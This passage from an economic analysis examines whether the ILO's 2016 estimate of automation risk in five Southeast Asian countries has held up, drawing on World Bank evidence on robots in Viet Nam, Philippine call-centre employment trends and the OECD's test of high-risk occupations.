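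Clerical workers score high on both measures, but the newer index often reverses the older one for other occupations. Frey and Osborne gave software application developers a 0.042 probability of automation, and the ILO now puts them in its second-highest class of exposure. Employees in that class are the best paid, whereas Chang and Huynh found the high risk among the low paid. Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, office and production work first and to reach creative work only after a long slowdown, but generative AI arrived before robots had mastered factory work.

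This is evidence against the order in which they expected jobs to become automatable, though not against every probability they gave. The newer index does not cover robots, so it cannot show whether a machine could do a Cambodian seamstress's job. Like the older estimate, it measures only what is technically possible, and for lack of data it does not account for poor digital infrastructure.

Phu Huynh, who co-wrote the 2016 study, now describes the prospects in milder terms. In April 2026 he and Felix Weidenkaff, both of the ILO, estimated that 21 to 28 per cent of jobs in selected ASEAN countries were exposed to generative AI. According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*, they put only 3 to 4 per cent at greater risk of complete replacement in countries such as the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand, and expected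 most of the other exposed jobs to change. But the index behind such estimates dates from May 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then, so its scores for office work and programming are more likely to be too low than too high.

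## How has employment in the five countries changed since?

So far there is no sign of the mass unemployment that some newspapers read into the 56 per cent. Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Future Jobs*, a World Bank book on technology and work in developing East Asia, that employment in the region remained high and wages were growing faster than productivity. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 5 per cent in July 2026. Part of that fall is recovery from the pandemic.

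Total employment is a poor test of the estimate, because population growth adds jobs regardless of automation and the definition of employment has changed. An international standard adopted in 2013 no longer counts people who farm mainly to feed their own household as employed, and countries have switched to it in different years. A new national total can be lower than the one Chang and Huynh used simply because it leaves out subsistence farmers.

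The kinds of work people do have changed more than the number of people working. Over the 2010s, workers left farming, mostly for low-productivity services and in smaller numbers for factories and better-paid services. Many of the jobs that the estimate classed as high-risk were in agriculture. Arias and colleagues found that farm machinery raised productivity but had little effect on the number of farm workers. They attribute farming's shrinking share of employment mainly to higher wages in manufacturing. A labourer who moves from a rice field to a factory has left a high-risk job without being replaced by a machine.

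Factories hired people while installing robots. Worldwide, manufacturing's share of employment tends to rise in the early years of robot adoption and then fall. In Viet Nam, industry's share of employment kept rising, and in Thailand it rose and then levelled off.

The World Bank (2025) described recent job growth in the region as largely low-productivity and often informal, with young people struggling to find work. It named trade barriers, uncertain policy and a weak world economy as problems for the region's exporters, alongside the spread of robots and AI.

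### Where robots are worth buying

Chang and Huynh did not estimate whether robots would save firms money. Arias and colleagues estimated this for three industries by comparing the price of a robot per worker replaced with the cost of employing that worker. In poorer countries, robots saved money only in industries such as rubber and plastics, which can use simple, cheap ones. Makers of electrical equipment need more advanced robots, and car factories need the most expensive kind, which firms use widely only in the region's higher-wage countries.

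Firms' robot purchases fit this pattern. Thailand started early, and its car industry had 54 per cent of the country's robots in 2022. Viet Nam had few before 2010 but has bought them quickly since, mostly for electronics and electrical equipment. Indonesia and the Philippines still have few, and nearly three-quarters of those in the Philippines are in rubber and plastics. Rich countries average about 17 robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers. If the 2018–22 pace continued, Viet Nam would reach that level around 2035 and Thailand around 2050. The ILO's forecast period of a "decade or two" ends in about 2036.

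The effect of low wages on automation matters most for the ILO's figures in the clothing industry. Arias and colleagues give textiles as an example of work that machines could technically do but that people may keep doing because their labour is cheap. They also name Cambodia as a country where many people do routine factory work but low wages reduce the gain from automating it. Chang and Huynh's figure of 88 per cent for Cambodian garment workers may therefore describe the tasks fairly but be a poor guide to whether factory owners will buy the machines.

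In a companion report, the ILO had expected sewing robots in rich countries to take orders away from Southeast Asia. An early test came in shoemaking, where Adidas built highly automated factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in November 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia. One company's closures do not prove that such factories will never be profitable. A fall in Cambodian garment orders today would not be good evidence of automation either, because the region's exports also face higher trade barriers.

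Employment in the Thai car industry did not fall at first as robot use rose. Arias and colleagues compared manufacturing industries in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, and found that employment grew between 2010 and 2020 in all those where robot use rose most. This doesn't prove that robots caused the growth, because a booming industry both buys machines and hires people. The comparison also ends before Chinese electric cars began to sell in large numbers in Thailand. If Thai car plants have cut jobs since, competition from those cars is at least as likely a reason as robots.

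### What robots did to jobs in Viet Nam

To separate the effect of robots from that of a boom, Arias and colleagues compared Vietnamese districts between 2014 and 2020. Nobody had counted the robots in each district, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it had in 2011, before most of the robots arrived:

exposure of a district = sum over industries of (industry's share of the district's jobs in 2011 × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

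If the electronics industry adds ten robots per 1,000 workers, a district with 20 per cent of its jobs in electronics gains 2 points of exposure, and one with 2 per cent gains 0.2. The test is whether employment grew faster in the first district than in the second.

Employment in districts with more robots could have grown faster for other reasons. For example, a surge in orders for Vietnamese electronics would lead factories both to install robots and to hire workers, making it look as if the robots had caused the hiring. Arias and colleagues therefore used only the part of Viet Nam's robot adoption that they could predict from average adoption in the same industries across 54 countries. They also controlled for fixed differences between districts, changes that affected a whole region, and initial differences in education, age and wages.

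On average, robots raised employment by around 10 per cent and labour income by around 5 per cent. The gains went to people with at least secondary schooling, and men and women benefited about equally. Workers over 50 benefited less than younger ones. Salaried jobs in routine physical work declined, including those of labourers, machine operators, assemblers and craft workers.

Total employment among the least educated barely changed, however, probably because those who lost formal jobs found informal ones. In districts with more robots, a larger share of low-skilled workers ended up in jobs without an employment pension, which is how the study defined informal work. An assembler who loses a factory job and starts selling food on the street is still employed in the statistics. Under Chang and Huynh's method, that person would be classed as at high risk of automation in both jobs.

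Arias and colleagues converted these effects into numbers of workers, and made a similar estimate for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam combined. The ILO's five countries included Cambodia rather than Malaysia.

| Effect of robots, 2018–22 | Five countries, with Malaysia instead of Cambodia | Viet Nam alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled formal workers displaced | 1.4 million (3.3% of such workers) | 66,800 (2%) |
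| Skilled formal jobs gained | 2 million (4.3%) | 254,700 (2.7%) |

The job figures are less firm than the book's launch suggested. The "2 million" became the headline, and the World Bank (2025) announced that new technology had so far raised employment, "contrary to popular fears". But a chapter of the book puts the five-country gain at 1.67 million jobs, for workers with tertiary education. For Viet Nam, the 90 per cent confidence intervals are 38,500 to 471,000 for jobs gained and 14,900 to 118,800 for workers displaced. These overlap, so the gain probably exceeded the loss but may not have.

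The Vietnamese and regional estimates are also hard to reconcile. Viet Nam has adopted robots faster than most of its neighbours, yet it accounts for less than 5 per cent of the 1.4 million displaced workers. The rest would have to come from the other four countries, two of which, Indonesia and the Philippines, have few robots. The two calculations may define low-skilled work differently, but either way, the regional totals are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

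The 10 per cent figure should be treated with caution for two further reasons. If people moved to robot-using districts from elsewhere in Viet Nam, the study would show a gain there even if the country as a whole had no more jobs than before. The method also may not fully separate the effects of robots from those of trade. Foreign firms were shifting production to Viet Nam during those years, partly because of tensions between China and the United States, and electronics was one of the industries that benefited. Electronics also uses many robots worldwide, so global robot adoption could predict which districts gained from the shift as well as which gained from robots.

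Other studies cited in *Future Jobs* had mixed results. Massimiliano Calì and Giorgio Presidente found that in Indonesia the gains from higher productivity outweighed the replacement of workers. Juthathip Jongwanich and colleagues found little displacement in Thailand and some movement into more skilled work. But Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang found that robots had a large negative effect on employment and wages in China. China uses far more robots than any of the five countries, which may see similar effects if they adopt more.

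Even at face value, the 1.4 million displaced workers equal only about 1 per cent of the 137 million workers the ILO considered at high risk. The two figures cover slightly different countries, and the smaller one includes only formal workers displaced by industrial robots over a few years. It excludes workers displaced by farm machines, software or online shops, any of which could affect many more people.

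### Shops, street sellers and drivers

Street and market sellers risk losing customers rather than being replaced by a machine. In its announcement of *Future Jobs*, the World Bank reported that online selling and ride-hailing had created opportunities for younger workers and for women with digital skills, but insecurity for some people in traditional retail and public transport. The announcement gave no estimate of how many sellers had lost business.

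The evidence about drivers is firmer, and may suggest what happens to sellers. When ride-hailing apps came to Viet Nam, motorbike drivers who already worked informally earned 20 per cent more, while taxi drivers who had held formal jobs saw no lasting benefit. The apps changed who got the fares, and on what terms, without automating the driving. A market seller who starts taking orders by phone could likewise gain at the expense of a shop assistant, and neither change would count as a machine taking over a job.

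### Philippine call centres

The Philippine BPO industry, where Chang and Huynh put 89 per cent of wage employees at high risk, has nearly doubled in size since. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 1.68 million of them in call centres and related services, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column in The Straits Times by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces* reports that call centres and related services added some 60,000 workers that year, and that the industry expects them to employ 1.73 million people in 2026.

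Most of this growth came before companies had AI that could hold a useful conversation with a customer, and it has slowed since. Employment across the industry grew by 8.2 per cent in 2023, was expected to grow by 4.4 per cent in 2025, and is forecast to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). Revenue is now growing faster than employment, which Ammachchi attributes partly to automation and partly to clients paying for results instead of hours worked.

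In July 2026 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's main body, cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. Sellers (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that the association blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and tougher competition from other countries. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan, since reaching 2.5 million would have taken growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be making clients hesitate.

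Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic. According to Rogelberg, he argues that AI makes each customer call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. There is some evidence that AI could make calls cheaper. In one American study, an AI assistant raised customer support agents' productivity by about 15 per cent, and the least experienced agents gained most. But if each agent handles 15 per cent more calls, the number of calls must grow by more than 15 per cent before call centres need more agents.

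Slok also points to falling Philippine unemployment as evidence that AI has not displaced office workers. This evidence is weak because the comparison starts in 2021 and BPO workers are a small part of the country's labour force.

Job losses may also be hard to see. Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status", suspending them for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi reports an allegation that one American company, TTEC, did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, but the complaint attributed the suspensions to the loss of a client, so it is not evidence of automation. A columnist in The Manila Times (2026) described a clearer case involving a worker at a large outsourcing firm where software gradually took over routine performance reports. The firm stopped hiring from outside and later cut half the worker's department, recording the losses as ordinary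 redundancies. This is one anonymous account, but it shows how AI could reduce employment without appearing in official records.

A hiring freeze would hurt new graduates first. In the United States, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. According to the Manila Times column, nobody has published Philippine BPO employment by age, so the same comparison cannot be made there. Manila Bulletin (2026) reported that call-centre and customer service posts were still the largest category on the Philippine job site Jobstreet in early 2026, with 13.9 per cent of listings, but advertisements do not show how many of those posts were open to beginners.

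Cost may protect some of these jobs for a while. Sellers cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that resolving a customer problem with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost now. Another firm, Cavell, expects the number of human call-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, but thinks there would be about 1.9 million more without automation. Both forecasts are uncertain because the technology's price and abilities change every few months.

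### Did high-risk occupations shrink?

A better test of automation scores is whether employment later grew more slowly in high-scoring occupations than in others. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) applied this test to 38 occupational groups in 21 rich countries between 2012 and 2019. It ranked the groups by the OECD's own risk estimates, which are also behind its figure of 14 per cent, and compared the riskier half with the safer half. Employment grew by 6 per cent on average in the riskier half and by 18 per cent in the safer half.

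The scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but not of which would disappear. Only a few groups shrank, including sales workers, skilled farm workers, and handicraft and printing workers. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Employment of assemblers, who were also near the top of the risk list, grew faster than average.

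Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall. The OECD suggests that higher productivity from automation may also have created jobs. Trade and rising levels of education could also have slowed growth in the at-risk occupations, so the gap between 6 and 18 per cent does not measure the effect of automation alone.

The OECD's comparison does not directly test Chang and Huynh's list, because it included none of the ILO's five countries and did not use Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The Vietnamese district study covers one of the five countries, but it is not a direct test either, because it sorted workers by skill and by how routine their work was. A direct test would need to follow each occupation in the five labour force surveys and compare its growth with the probability Chang and Huynh assigned to it. It would also need to treat farm labourers separately,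 because if many of them have left for factory wages, the probabilities would look accurate even though machines did not cause the decline.
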